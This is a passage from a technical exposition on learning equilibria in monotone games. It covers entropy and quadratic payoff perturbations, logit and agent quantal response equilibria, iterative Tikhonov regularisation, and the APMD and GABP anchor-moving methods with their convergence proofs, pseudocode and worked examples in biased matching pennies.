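Unlike the logarithmic bound, this one gets looser as μ falls, because a weaker penalty lets the players move further from the anchor. It is also the tighter of the two only when the anchor is very good. For payoffs of at most 1 and three actions each, at μ = 0.2, it improves on 2μ ln 3 only if ε is below about 0.009. In biased matching pennies, the uniform anchor has a summed exploitability of 4.5, and the bound at μ = 1 is 46.9, although no pair of strategies in that game has an exploitability above 11. Kubicek and colleagues warn that if a program applies the method only to the part of the game it has reached, the bound covers only that part, and exploitability in the whole game can increase by more.

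### Which equilibrium remains as the perturbation vanishes

A monotone game can have many equilibria, but for each μ the perturbed game has only one, x̂. As μ tends to zero, the exploitability of x̂ tends to zero, so every limit point x° of the perturbed equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. The divergence inequality holds at every μ, so it also holds in the limit, which gives D(x°, r) ≤ D(x⋆, r) for every equilibrium x⋆. Because D is strictly convex in its first argument, only one equilibrium satisfies this. The perturbed equilibria therefore converge to the equilibrium with the smallest divergence from the anchor. With entropy penalties and a uniform anchor, this is the equilibrium with the highest total entropy.

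The penalty and the anchor both affect which equilibrium is reached in the limit. Suppose, for example, that the second player in matching pennies has two identical ways to show tails. In every equilibrium this player shows heads half the time and may divide the other half between the two tails actions freely. With a uniform anchor, the limit is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With the anchor (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), an entropy penalty keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the tails actions, so the limit is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). A quadratic penalty subtracts the same amount from both tails actions, which gives (0.5, 0.45, 0.05).

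Outside monotone games, there may be several perturbed equilibria at the same temperature. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit model still selects a unique Nash equilibrium in almost all finite games. A path of logit equilibria starts from uniform play at infinite temperature and ends at this equilibrium, which they named the limiting logit equilibrium. Programs compute it by lowering the temperature in small steps and solving the game again at each one. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) cites a result by Theodore Turocy that the path can turn back, so a program may have to raise the temperature for a while to stay on it. The path has no such turning points above some finite temperature.

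A game with a unique Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. This is consistent with the uniqueness result for monotone games, because a symmetric prisoner's dilemma is monotone only if the gain from defecting is the same whatever the other player does.

### What happens to dominated actions

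A strictly dominated action earns less than some other action whatever the opponents do, so no Nash equilibrium uses it, but a logit equilibrium gives every action positive probability. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* shows that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a logit equilibrium plays each of a player's d actions with probability at least 1/((d − 1)e^(1/μ) + 1). With ten actions, this lower bound is about 0.039 at μ = 1 and 0.000005 at μ = 0.1.

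The logit formula also limits how often players make such mistakes. With a uniform anchor, an action that always earns at least δ less than another has at most e^(−δ/μ) times the other's probability, so its probability shrinks exponentially in 1/μ. A quadratic penalty can make that probability exactly zero at a positive μ. With two actions and a uniform anchor, the worse action has probability ½ − δ/(2μ), which reaches zero when μ falls to δ.

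A weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse, can survive in the limit. Suppose the first player of a zero-sum game earns 0 from either action if the opponent plays left, but 2 from the first action and 1 from the second if the opponent plays right. Right is strictly dominated for the opponent, who plays it with a probability below e^(−1/μ). The first action's advantage shrinks at the same rate, much faster than μ, so the penalty largely determines the first player's choice. In the limit, the first player uses the weakly dominated action half the time.

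### Why sequential games have two versions

In a game with several moves, a player can make mistakes in two ways. The player may make one logit choice among complete plans for the game, or a separate logit choice at each decision point, knowing that later choices will also contain mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey defined the second version, the agent quantal response equilibrium, in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998).

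The two versions differ even for one player with two decisions. The player first chooses either to stop, which pays 1, or to continue. A player who continues chooses between left, which pays 1, and right, which pays 0. We solve the agent version backwards, at temperature 1. At the second decision the player chooses left with probability 0.731, so continuing is worth 0.731 on average. Since stopping pays 1, the player continues with probability 0.433.

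With complete plans, the player has three options: stop, continue and go left, or continue and go right. Their logit weights are e, e and 1, so the probability of continuing is 0.578. The difference arises because two plans involve continuing and only one involves stopping. In effect, the value of continuing includes the entropy of the later choice, so it is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. If the plans that involve stopping also specify what the player would have done after continuing, there are four plans, and the probability of continuing falls to 0.406.

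Game theorists often assume that games with the same distinct plans and payoffs should be played the same way, and call this the invariance principle. McKelvey and Palfrey say the agent version of their model systematically violates it. The model depends on the order of the decisions and on how the game divides them into steps.

The version of the quantal response equilibrium that a learning algorithm reaches depends on where it applies the penalty. The weighted entropy penalty that Sokota and colleagues use for sequence-form strategies gives the equilibrium over distinct plans. If they apply their update separately at each decision point, its fixed points are agent quantal response equilibria. Gambit, a software package for game theory, computes the agent version by default and has an option for the version over distinct plans.

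The bounds on the players' gains also differ. Over complete plans, a player can gain at most μ times the logarithm of the number of distinct plans. In the agent version, the bound is the sum of μ ln d over the decisions the player may face in a single play. In Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck, the first player has 27 distinct plans and the second has 64, so the summed exploitability is at most 7.45μ. A single play contains at most two decisions by the first player and one by the second, each between two actions, so the bound for the agent version is 2.08μ. The bound over plans is larger because its penalty counts in full the decisions for all three cards a player could hold, although the player holds only one.

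### Penalising only one player

Penalizing only one player's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game may leave that player's equilibrium strategy unchanged. Abe and colleagues proved that this holds for quadratic penalties below a certain strength. Biased matching pennies illustrates why, and in that game an entropy penalty also leaves the strategy unchanged.

If the first player chooses the first action with probability p, they earn 2p − 1 when the opponent plays the first action and 10 − 11p when the opponent plays the second. The payoff they can guarantee is the smaller of the two. It rises with slope 2 up to p = 11/13 and then falls with slope −11, so it has a sharp peak at the equilibrium.

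Adding an entropy penalty for this player only changes both slopes at the peak by −μ ln 5.5, or −1.705μ. For μ below 2/1.705 = 1.17, the left slope stays positive and the right slope stays negative, so the peak stays exactly at 11/13. At μ = 1, the temperature at which penalties on both players moved p to 0.675, penalizing only the first player does not change that player's strategy. With a quadratic penalty, the limit on μ is 26/9, or about 2.89.

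A penalty on the second player would round off the peak, because the second player would mix the two replies instead of always choosing the one that is worse for the first player. At p = 11/13 the two replies are equally good, so the second player would choose each half the time, and the first player's payoff would have slope (2 − 11)/2 = −4.5. With no kink there, any nonzero slope moves the optimum.

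For the general theorem, suppose the first player chooses x to minimise a cost xᵀAy, which the second player chooses y to maximise. Both strategy sets are polytopes, that is, bounded sets with flat faces, such as the sets of mixed strategies or sequence-form strategies. The worst-case cost g(x) is the maximum of xᵀAy over y. It is piecewise linear, and grows by at least α for each unit of distance from the set X⋆ of optimal strategies. Add the penalty (μ/2)‖x‖², which for mixed strategies has the same effect as anchoring at the uniform strategy. Let x^μ be the new optimum, let x̄ be the point of X⋆ nearest to it, and let δ be the distance between them. Moving from x^μ to x̄ lowers g by at least αδ and raises the penalty by at most μ(‖x̄‖δ − δ²/2). Since x^μ is optimal, the move cannot lower the total, so

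0 ≤ (μ‖x̄‖ − α)δ − μδ²/2.

If R is the largest length of any strategy in the first player's set, then either δ is zero or δ ≤ 2(R − α/μ). When μ ≤ α/R, δ must be zero, so x^μ is an exact equilibrium strategy of the original game. As μ increases past α/R, the shift grows gradually from zero.

Abe and colleagues also proved that penalising both players almost never has this property. They consider games with a unique interior equilibrium in which neither player randomises uniformly. Suppose that quadratic penalties on both players left x⋆ unchanged. Against x⋆ all of the second player's actions earn the same, so only the penalty would affect the second player's choice, and the second player would play the uniform strategy. But x⋆ is the penalised best reply to the uniform strategy for at most one value of μ, which is

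(ū − v)/(‖x⋆‖² − 1/m),

where ū is the cost when both players randomise uniformly, v is the cost at equilibrium and m is the number of the first player's actions. In symmetric games such as rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, ū and v are both zero, so no positive μ works. Different strengths for the two players do not help, since the second player's strength does not enter the formula.

The proof of the linear rate combines two bounds. When the size η of the alternating gradient steps is small enough, each step lowers the squared distance to the perturbed equilibria by at least half the squared length of the step. Because the payoffs are bilinear and the strategy sets have flat faces, the length of a step is at least η/β times the distance that remains after it, for a constant β that depends on the game and on μ. So each step divides the squared distance by at least 1 + η²/(2β²).

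The threshold α/R is usually unknown, so Abe and colleagues start with any μ, learn until play has almost settled, and halve μ if the summed exploitability in the original game is still above a target ε. Once μ is below the threshold, the perturbation causes no error, so the number of halvings does not grow as the target gets stricter. The total number of steps grows only as ln(1/ε).

The theorem guarantees an unchanged equilibrium strategy only for the player with the penalty. In biased matching pennies with an entropy penalty on the first player at μ = 1, the second player's equilibrium probability is 0.977, further from 11/13 than with penalties on both. To find a full equilibrium, players must learn twice, with the penalty on a different player each time, and combine the two results. The argument also depends on the kink, which curved strategy sets or nonlinear payoffs can remove.

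The threshold can be very low even in small games. Suppose each player has three actions, and the cost is γ, 2γ or 1, depending on the action, when they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. The exact threshold is then 2γ(2γ + 3)/(1 + 4γ − 4γ²), which is 0.47 for γ = 0.1 and 0.058 for γ = 0.01. In games with several moves, the proof of the linear rate covers the plain quadratic penalty but not the version weighted by reach probabilities, which takes less computation.

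## Proofs about removing the shift

A stronger penalty speeds up learning but shifts the equilibrium more. Players who keep the penalty's strength and anchor fixed must therefore decide in advance how much error to accept.

Players can avoid this trade-off by weakening the penalty as they learn, or by keeping its strength fixed and moving its anchor. With exact feedback, both methods converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

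### Weakening the penalty at every step

Iterative Tikhonov regularisation lowers the strength a little at each step. It adapts a technique that Andrey Tikhonov developed for ill-posed problems, whose solutions may not be unique or stable. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2010), in *Single Timescale Regularized Stochastic Approximation Schemes for Monotone Nash games under Uncertainty*, studied the update

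zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − hₖ[F(zₖ) + μₖzₖ]),

which is a gradient step with a quadratic penalty anchored at zero. Both the step size hₖ and the strength μₖ shrink over time.

Let yₖ be the perturbed equilibrium at strength μₖ. As μₖ tends to zero, yₖ converges to the equilibrium of the original game that lies closest to the anchor, which here is the one with the smallest length. The players therefore chase a moving target, and the proof has to show that they catch up with it. To measure how fast the target moves, Koshal and colleagues insert yₖ₋₁ into the variational inequality for yₖ, and yₖ into the one for yₖ₋₁:

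⟨F(yₖ) + μₖyₖ, yₖ₋₁ − yₖ⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(yₖ₋₁) + μₖ₋₁yₖ₋₁, yₖ − yₖ₋₁⟩ ≥ 0.

Adding the two and using monotonicity to remove F gives

‖yₖ − yₖ₋₁‖ ≤ M(μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)/μₖ,

where M is the largest length of any yₖ. The target's movement is thus limited by the relative drop in strength. Meanwhile, each step shrinks the players' distance to the target by a fraction of order hₖμₖ.

The convergence theorem needs three things from the two sequences:

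- The step size must satisfy hₖ(μ₀ + L)² ≤ cμₖ for some c < 1, so that the penalty outweighs the overshoot of each gradient step.
- The sum of hₖμₖ over all steps must be infinite. Otherwise the penalties would never fully remove the players' initial distance from the target.
- The strength must fall slowly enough for the target's movement in each step to be small compared with hₖμₖ.

Koshal and colleagues show that if hₖ = k⁻ᵃ and μₖ = k⁻ᵇ, with a > b > 0 and a + b < 1, play converges to the equilibrium of smallest norm in every monotone game that has an equilibrium and a Lipschitz gradient map.

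The method is slow because of the first two conditions. Since hₖ can be at most a constant times μₖ, the sum of hₖμₖ is at most a constant times the sum of μₖ². That sum is finite if μₖ falls faster than 1/√k, so the strength, and with it the general bound on the shift, cannot fall faster than that. The players also lag behind the target by a distance of order kᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹, the ratio of the target's movement to the players' progress per step. Balancing the lag against the shift gives a and b close to 1/3, and a gap of order k^(−1/3). At that rate, the strength takes a million steps to fall to 0.01. Koshal and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate.

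The players' step sizes must also be nearly equal. Unequal step sizes have the same effect as multiplying each player's payoff by a different number, which can make a monotone game non-monotone. The penalty has to offset this, and it can offset less as it weakens. If L = 1 and c = ½, then once the penalty's strength has fallen to 0.01, the largest step size may exceed the smallest by at most 0.125 percent.

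### Halving the strength in stages

The older form of Tikhonov regularisation solves each perturbed game almost completely before weakening the perturbation. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games*, avoid it because players who see only their own payoffs can't coordinate as much as it requires. When players can coordinate, however, learning in stages has a much better guarantee.

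*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-player zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information. The players use optimistic mirror descent on sequence-form strategies, with a penalty that is a weighted sum of entropies or squared Euclidean norms over the decision points. When the penalty strength μ is fixed, each step multiplies the divergence from the perturbed equilibrium by at most 1 − hμ. The step size h can be as large as 1/(8P), where P is the combined length of the two players' strategy vectors. This limit does not depend on μ, so the players can keep the same step size when they weaken the penalty.

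A stage at strength μ takes on the order of 1/μ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and brings the players close enough to the perturbed equilibrium for the gap function to be of order μ. The players then halve μ and begin the next stage, which takes about twice as long. Because the lengths double, the last stage takes about as many steps as all the earlier ones combined. After T steps, both μ and the gap are therefore of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. With plain gradient steps, each stage would take on the order of 1/μ² steps, and the same argument would give a gap of order 1/√T.

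Liu and colleagues also bound the distance to the nearest equilibrium. In these games the gap is at least a positive constant times that distance, so the distance falls at the same 1/T rate, though that constant may be tiny. Unlike earlier guarantees for optimistic multiplicative weights, this one does not require the equilibrium to be unique.

Liu and colleagues had less success with counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method in poker programs, which runs a separate learner at every decision point. With quadratic penalties whose strength is proportional to the target accuracy, the best of the first T strategy profiles has a gap of order T^(−1/4), but the players still have to find out which profile that is. They proved that the last iterate converges, without a rate, only when every action must keep some minimum probability. The method is harder to analyse because the payoffs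 at each decision point depend on the learners at all the others, so each learner's problem keeps changing.

### Moving the anchor

Perolat and colleagues instead keep μ fixed. The players learn the perturbed equilibrium, make it the new anchor, and repeat. Let r⁰ be the first anchor and rᵏ the perturbed equilibrium of the game whose penalties are anchored at rᵏ⁻¹. If the anchor stops moving, so that rᵏ = rᵏ⁻¹, the gradient of the penalty is zero at rᵏ. The perturbed game then has the same variational inequality at rᵏ as the original game, so rᵏ is an exact equilibrium of the original game.

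With a quadratic penalty, the variational inequality for rᵏ is equivalent to

rᵏ = Π(rᵏ⁻¹ − F(rᵏ)/μ).

This is the proximal point method with step size 1/μ. Players cannot normally carry it out, but with a perturbation they can find the new profile by ordinary learning, at a linear rate. Entropy penalties give the corresponding form of multiplicative weights, in which each player multiplies the probability of every action by exp(payoff/μ), using the payoffs at the new profile.

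The perturbation strength μ now affects the speed of learning but not the final error. In the xy game with quadratic penalties, each update of the anchor divides its distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 1/μ²), which is 1.41 at μ = 1 and about 10 at μ = 0.1. A weaker penalty therefore needs fewer anchor updates but more learning steps between them.

Convergence follows from applying the divergence inequality for perturbed equilibria to each round in turn. For every equilibrium x⋆ of the original game,

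D(x⋆, rᵏ) ≤ D(x⋆, rᵏ⁻¹) − D(rᵏ, rᵏ⁻¹).

Perolat and colleagues prove it for a Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over decision points. No update moves the anchor further from any equilibrium, and the divergence falls by at least as much as the anchor has just moved. Adding the inequalities for K updates cancels all the intermediate terms:

D(r¹, r⁰) + D(r², r¹) + … + D(rᴷ, rᴷ⁻¹) ≤ D(x⋆, r⁰).

The right side does not depend on K, so the movements must tend to zero. Any limit point of the anchors is then a resting point, and therefore an equilibrium. Because the divergence from that equilibrium never increases, the whole sequence converges to it.

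For monotone games with several moves, Perolat and colleagues could complete this proof only if all equilibria are interior, and they conjectured that this condition is unnecessary. Abe and colleagues proved convergence for monotone games without this condition in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*. Their theorem covers every penalty that is the Bregman divergence of a strongly convex function, provided that the players solve each perturbed game exactly. In games with mixed strategies, they also cover some penalties that are not Bregman divergences, such as KL(r, x), which reverses the usual order of the arguments and acts like a mutation towards the anchor. For these, the first anchor must give every action positive probability.

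In two-player zero-sum games, quadratic penalties give a linear rate in the number of updates. Let R be the largest distance between two strategy profiles. The variational inequality at rᵏ implies that the gap there is at most μR‖rᵏ − rᵏ⁻¹‖, and the gap is also at least a constant α times the distance from rᵏ to the nearest equilibrium. So if the anchor is still far from equilibrium, the last update must have moved it a long way, and the inequality above guarantees more progress from a longer move. Each update therefore divides the squared distance to equilibrium by at least 1 + α²/(μR)², which is close to 1 when α is small.

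### Five rounds of biased matching pennies

In biased matching pennies with entropy penalties at μ = 1, learning from a uniform anchor brings the probabilities of the players' first actions to p = 0.675 and q = 0.902, against 0.846 for both at equilibrium. In the second round these strategies become the anchors. Each player's log-odds are now those of the anchor plus the payoff difference:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.731 + 13q − 11 and ln(q/(1 − q)) = 2.224 + 11 − 13p.

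The solution is p = 0.835 and q = 0.915. The first player could gain 0.147 by deviating and the second 0.013, so the summed exploitability falls from 0.455 to 0.159. The table continues the calculation. The divergence is measured from the equilibrium and summed over both players.

| Anchor after round | p | q | Summed exploitability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.500 | 0.528 |
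| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.455 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.421 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.329 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.168 | 0.0006 |

The divergence falls in every round, as the inequality requires, but the exploitability rises in the third. The anchors spiral towards the equilibrium, and at the same distance from it, exploitability is higher in some directions than in others. In round 3 the first player chooses the first action too often, so the second player's second action earns 0.431 more than its first. The second player uses the first action 87 percent of the time, so it could gain a lot by switching. In round 2 the second player already played its better action 91 percent of the time, so it had little to gain. Close to the equilibrium, each further round divides the divergence by about 3.9, so the exploitability also tends to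 zero, though not steadily. A program that stops as soon as exploitability rises would stop too early here.

### Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent

The calculation assumes that the players solve each perturbed game exactly. In Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent, or APMD, they instead take a fixed number of steps, S, before moving the anchor, which Abe and colleagues call the slingshot strategy. The method allows different divergences for the payoff perturbation and for the penalty on movement. When both are half the squared distance, each player runs the following program:

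```
APMD, player i
inputs: step size h, strength μ, interval S, starting strategy x

r ← x                                  (the anchor)
for t = 1, 2, …, T:
    g ← gradient of player i's payoff at the current profile
    x ← Π( x + h · [ g − μ(x − r) ] )
    if t is a multiple of S:
        r ← x                          (move the anchor)
```

If S is infinite, the anchor never moves and the players run gradient ascent with a fixed quadratic penalty. If S = 1, the anchor always equals the current strategy, so the penalty vanishes and the players run plain gradient ascent, which spirals outwards in the xy game. The interval S must be long enough for the players to get close to each perturbed equilibrium.

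Abe and colleagues prove that the gap function at the last iterate is of order ln T/√T in every monotone game whose gradient map is bounded and Lipschitz with constant L. The perturbation strength μ can be any positive constant, but the step size must be below 2μ/(3μ² + 8L²) and S must grow in proportion to ln T.

1. Between two updates of the anchor, the distance to the current perturbed equilibrium x̂ shrinks exponentially. With S proportional to ln T, the error that remains is as small as the rest of the proof needs.
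2. The gap at x̂ is at most μR‖x̂ − r‖, by the variational inequality of the perturbed game. The gap at the new anchor is larger only by an amount proportional to its distance from x̂.
3. The distance ‖x̂ − r‖ is of order 1/√K after K updates.

To see where the third bound comes from, suppose that the players solve each game exactly. Then the squared lengths of the anchor's moves add up to at most R², and no move is longer than the one before it. The second fact is proved in the same way as the limit on how fast a Tikhonov target moves, by inserting each of two successive anchors into the other's variational inequality and adding the results. The last of K moves therefore has length at most R/√K. Since the players fit about T/ln T anchor updates into T steps, the rate is 1/√T up to logarithms.

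Abe and colleagues left open whether APMD could do better. The xy game shows that it cannot when updates are exact. If the players' costs are νxy and −νxy, each update divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + ν²/μ². With ν = μ/√(K − 1), the last of K moves still has length about 0.61/√K times the initial distance, and the gap is of the same order. *Optimal Nonergodic Sublinear Convergence Rate of Proximal Point Algorithm* (Gu and Yang, 2019) settled the general case by computing the exact worst-case rate of the proximal point method and finding a two-dimensional problem that attains it. A sharper analysis therefore cannot improve the 1/√K rate, and a faster method has to choose its anchors differently.

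### One more term

Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, add one term to the APMD update. Their method is Gradient Ascent with Boosting Payoff Perturbation, or GABP:

```
GABP, player i
inputs: step size h, strength μ, interval S, starting strategy x

r₀ ← x;  r ← x;  k ← 1
for t = 1, 2, …, T:
    g ← gradient of player i's payoff at the current profile
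    x ← Π( x + h · [ g − μ(x − r) − μ(r − r₀)/(k + 1) ] )
    if t is a multiple of S:
        r ← x;  k ← k + 1
```

The new term is μ(r − r₀)/(k + 1), where r₀ is the starting strategy. Together, the two penalty terms equal μ(x − a), with

a = (k·r + r₀)/(k + 1).

So the players still learn under an ordinary quadratic penalty of strength μ, but its anchor is now a weighted average of their latest solution and their starting point. The weight on the starting point is 1/2 in the first interval, where the two points coincide, then 1/3, then 1/4. Halpern's method uses the same weights for individual steps, and GABP in effect applies them to whole intervals of learning.

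The xy game shows why returning to the start helps. Write the anchor as a complex number and let c = 1/(1 − iν/μ), the factor by which one exact proximal step multiplies it. With APMD the anchor after k updates is cᵏr⁰. The absolute value of c is close to 1 when the coupling ν is weak, so the anchor keeps circling at almost the same distance. With the extra term it becomes

r⁰(c + c² + … + cᵏ + cᵏ)/(k + 1).

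This is an average of copies of the starting point rotated by different angles, and the copies largely cancel. With μ = 1 and ν = 0.05, APMD's anchor is still at 61 percent of its initial distance from the equilibrium after 400 updates, while GABP's is at 5 percent.

A strong coupling reverses the result. With μ = ν = 1, APMD reduces the distance to 0.1 percent of its initial value in 20 updates. GABP reduces it only to 5 percent, because its extra term keeps pulling the players back toward their starting point. That term improves the worst case but slows convergence in easy games.

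### How the proof reaches 1/T

The APMD proof adds up the squared lengths of the anchor's moves, which shows only that the last move's length is of order 1/√k. For GABP, Abe and colleagues multiply the squared length by k² and show that a quantity containing this term hardly increases. If k² times the squared length stays bounded, the length is of order 1/k.

The argument is short if the players solve each perturbed game exactly. Let rᵏ be the solution of round k and aᵏ the anchor of that round, so that aᵏ = (k·rᵏ⁻¹ + r⁰)/(k + 1), and let dᵏ = rᵏ − aᵏ. The quantity is

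Qₖ = ½k(k + 1)‖dᵏ‖² + k⟨r⁰ − rᵏ⁻¹, dᵏ⟩.

Inserting rᵏ and rᵏ⁻¹ into each other's variational inequalities and using monotonicity gives

⟨dᵏ − dᵏ⁻¹, rᵏ − rᵏ⁻¹⟩ ≤ 0.

By the definition of the anchor, rᵏ − rᵏ⁻¹ equals dᵏ + (r⁰ − rᵏ⁻¹)/(k + 1). Substituting this and multiplying by k(k + 1) turns the inequality into

Qₖ ≤ Qₖ₋₁ − ½k(k + 1)‖dᵏ − dᵏ⁻¹‖².

So Qₖ never rises above its first value, ‖d¹‖², which is at most R². The inner product in Qₖ is at least −R‖dᵏ‖, and therefore

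½k(k + 1)‖dᵏ‖² ≤ R² + kR‖dᵏ‖.

Solving for ‖dᵏ‖ gives ‖dᵏ‖ ≤ 3.3R/(k + 1). The gap at rᵏ is at most μR‖dᵏ‖, and therefore at most 3.3μR²/(k + 1). The corresponding bound for APMD is μR²/√k.

The substitution works because the weight 1/(k + 1) cancels the factor k + 1 in front of the inner product. Abe and colleagues believe this weight is the best compromise. A weight that shrank faster would stabilise the players less, and one that shrank more slowly would hold them near their starting point for longer.

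When the players stop each round after S steps, Qₖ can rise slightly because of the remaining error. Abe and colleagues choose S so that this error is of order 1/k³, which is small enough even after the weighting by k². Their theorem allows any μ > 0 and any step size below μ/(L + μ)². At every step t up to T, the gap is at most

17R²(S + 1)(μ + 1/h + L)/t, where S = 6 ln(3(T + 1))/ln(1 + hμ).

The rate is therefore (ln T)/T. Yoon and Ryu's lower bound for gradient methods is of order 1/T, so GABP is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

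The constants are large. In the xy game R² = 8 and L = 1, and with μ = 1 and h = 0.2 the bound does not fall below 0.01 until about 60 million steps. Under the theorem, the players would then move the anchor roughly every 600 steps. Abe and colleagues moved it every 10 or 20 steps in their tests with exact feedback, so the theorem does not cover the settings that work in practice.

The theorem also bounds each player's dynamic regret, which compares the player's payoff in each round with that of the best reply to the opponents' strategies in that round. This is a much stricter standard than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If every player uses GABP, the most a player could gain by deviating in round t is at most the gap, which is of order (ln T)/t. Summing these gains over all rounds gives a dynamic regret of at most order (ln T)².

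### Comparison with unperturbed methods

The table lists last-iterate guarantees with exact feedback, measured by the gap function. Accelerated optimistic gradient, which Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng published in 2023, applies Halpern's idea to bounded sets using optimistic steps. It mixes the starting point into the penalty on movement at every step, whereas GABP mixes it into the anchor of the payoff perturbation.

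| Method | What happens to the payoffs | Gap after T steps | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Unchanged | 1/√T | All monotone games |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | Unchanged | 1/T | All monotone games |
| Iterative Tikhonov (Koshal and colleagues) | Penalty weakens at every step | Tends to zero, no rate given | All monotone games |
| Halving in stages (Liu and colleagues) | Penalty weakens in stages | 1/T, up to logarithms | Two-player zero-sum games |
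| APMD | Fixed strength, moving anchor | ln T/√T | All monotone games |
| GABP | Fixed strength, moving anchor pulled towards the start | ln T/T | All monotone games |

With exact feedback, perturbing the payoffs does not improve the rate. GABP matches accelerated optimistic gradient only up to an extra logarithm in the gap, and its dynamic regret is of order (ln T)², compared with ln T for accelerated optimistic gradient. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) describes the exact-gradient case as well understood in several classes of games, including matrix games, where optimistic gradient steps have a linear rate.

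The perturbed methods have a different advantage, which appears when feedback is noisy. Their proofs measure progress as the distance between an anchor and a perturbed equilibrium, neither of which involves the gradient observed at any single step. The proof for accelerated optimistic gradient instead uses the difference between two successive gradients, which stays large under random errors even when the players have stopped moving. For general monotone games with noisy feedback, Abe and colleagues list no last-iterate rate for the unperturbed methods in the table, but APMD and GABP both have one.

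## Learning from noisy gradients or from payoffs alone

The convergence rates for moving anchors assume that each player sees the exact payoff gradient. Players often have only an estimate of it, because payoffs are random or the full gradient takes too long to compute. Whether a learning rule still converges then depends on how strongly each step pulls the players towards equilibrium relative to the error it adds.

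### Pull and error in a single step

Let σ² be the variance of the errors, summed over all players. The errors have mean zero, so they do not change the average position after a gradient step of size h, but they add up to h²σ² to the expected squared distance from equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game with constant α, an expected squared distance of d therefore becomes at most

(1 − 2hα + h²L²)d + h²σ².

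The pull is proportional to the step size h and the error to h². With a small constant step size, d settles near hσ²/(2α), so smaller steps bring the players closer to equilibrium. If the step size shrinks as 1/(αt), d falls roughly as σ²/(α²t). Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe this 1/T rate as optimal in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*. With a payoff perturbation, the same calculation holds in every monotone game, with μ in place of α and the perturbed equilibrium x̂ as the target.

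Extragradient has a much weaker pull. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, add a random error of variance σ² to the first player's gradient in the xy game, with no bounds on the strategies. Each step then turns d into exactly

(1 − h² + h⁴)d + (1 + h²)h²σ².

The pull and the error are both of order h², so smaller steps weaken them equally. If d is at least σ², it stays at least σ² after the step, and if d is below σ², the step increases it. Players who start away from the equilibrium therefore never converge to it, whatever the step sizes and however small the variance.

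Optimistic steps have a similar weakness. They correct each gradient by adding the difference between the two latest ones. In the xy game, that difference is about h times the distance to equilibrium, so it shrinks with the step size, but the errors in the two gradients do not. In a single step, the combination 2F(wₖ) − F(wₖ₋₁) has five times the error variance of one gradient, although part of the error returns with the opposite sign in the next step and cancels. Noise affects averages much less. The average iterate of extragradient still converges at a 1/√T rate in monotone games with noisy gradients.

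### Extragradient with two step sizes

Hsieh and colleagues fix extragradient by making the trial step longer than the real one. With a trial step of size γ and a real step of size η, the exact update in the xy game multiplies the complex number z by 1 − ηγ + iη. A gradient step of size η with a quadratic penalty of strength γ, anchored at the equilibrium, multiplies z by the same factor. A long trial step therefore damps the circling as a perturbation would, without moving the equilibrium. The pull is now about 2ηγ and the error about η²σ², so the players can reduce the error relative to the pull by shrinking η alone. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, d settles near 0.013σ², while equal step sizes leave it at σ² or more.

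The players converge with probability one in every monotone game with a Lipschitz gradient map, unbounded strategy sets and at least one equilibrium. The sum of γη over all steps must be infinite, while the sums of η² and γ²η must be finite. The two step sizes γ and η therefore cannot be equal, since γη would equal η² and its sum would have to be both infinite and finite. One suitable choice is γ = t^(−0.1) and η = t^(−0.9), with both scaled down if L is large.

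The rates need further assumptions. The squared distance to equilibrium falls as 1/t if F is affine, as in the xy game, and as t^(−1/3) if the length of F is at least proportional to the distance. The constants depend on the game. With costs νxy and −νxy, the pull drops to 2ηγν², which is very small when the coupling ν is weak, while a penalty of strength μ gives a pull of 2ημ for every ν. Hsieh and other colleagues extended the separation of step sizes to no-regret learning in 2022, but Abe and colleagues classify both results as convergence without a general rate.

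### Games that need neither a penalty nor a trial step

Some games that are not strongly monotone have enough pull of their own. A game is co-coercive if some λ > 0 satisfies

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ λ‖F(x) − F(y)‖² for all x and y.

The overshoot of a gradient step is h²‖F(z) − F(z⋆)‖², and in a co-coercive game the pull is at least 2hλ‖F(z) − F(z⋆)‖², so the pull outweighs the overshoot when h is below 2λ. Strongly monotone games with a Lipschitz gradient map are co-coercive with λ = α/L², and games with a smooth concave potential are also co-coercive. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are not co-coercive, because ⟨F(z) − F(z⋆), z − z⋆⟩ is always zero even though F(z) varies.

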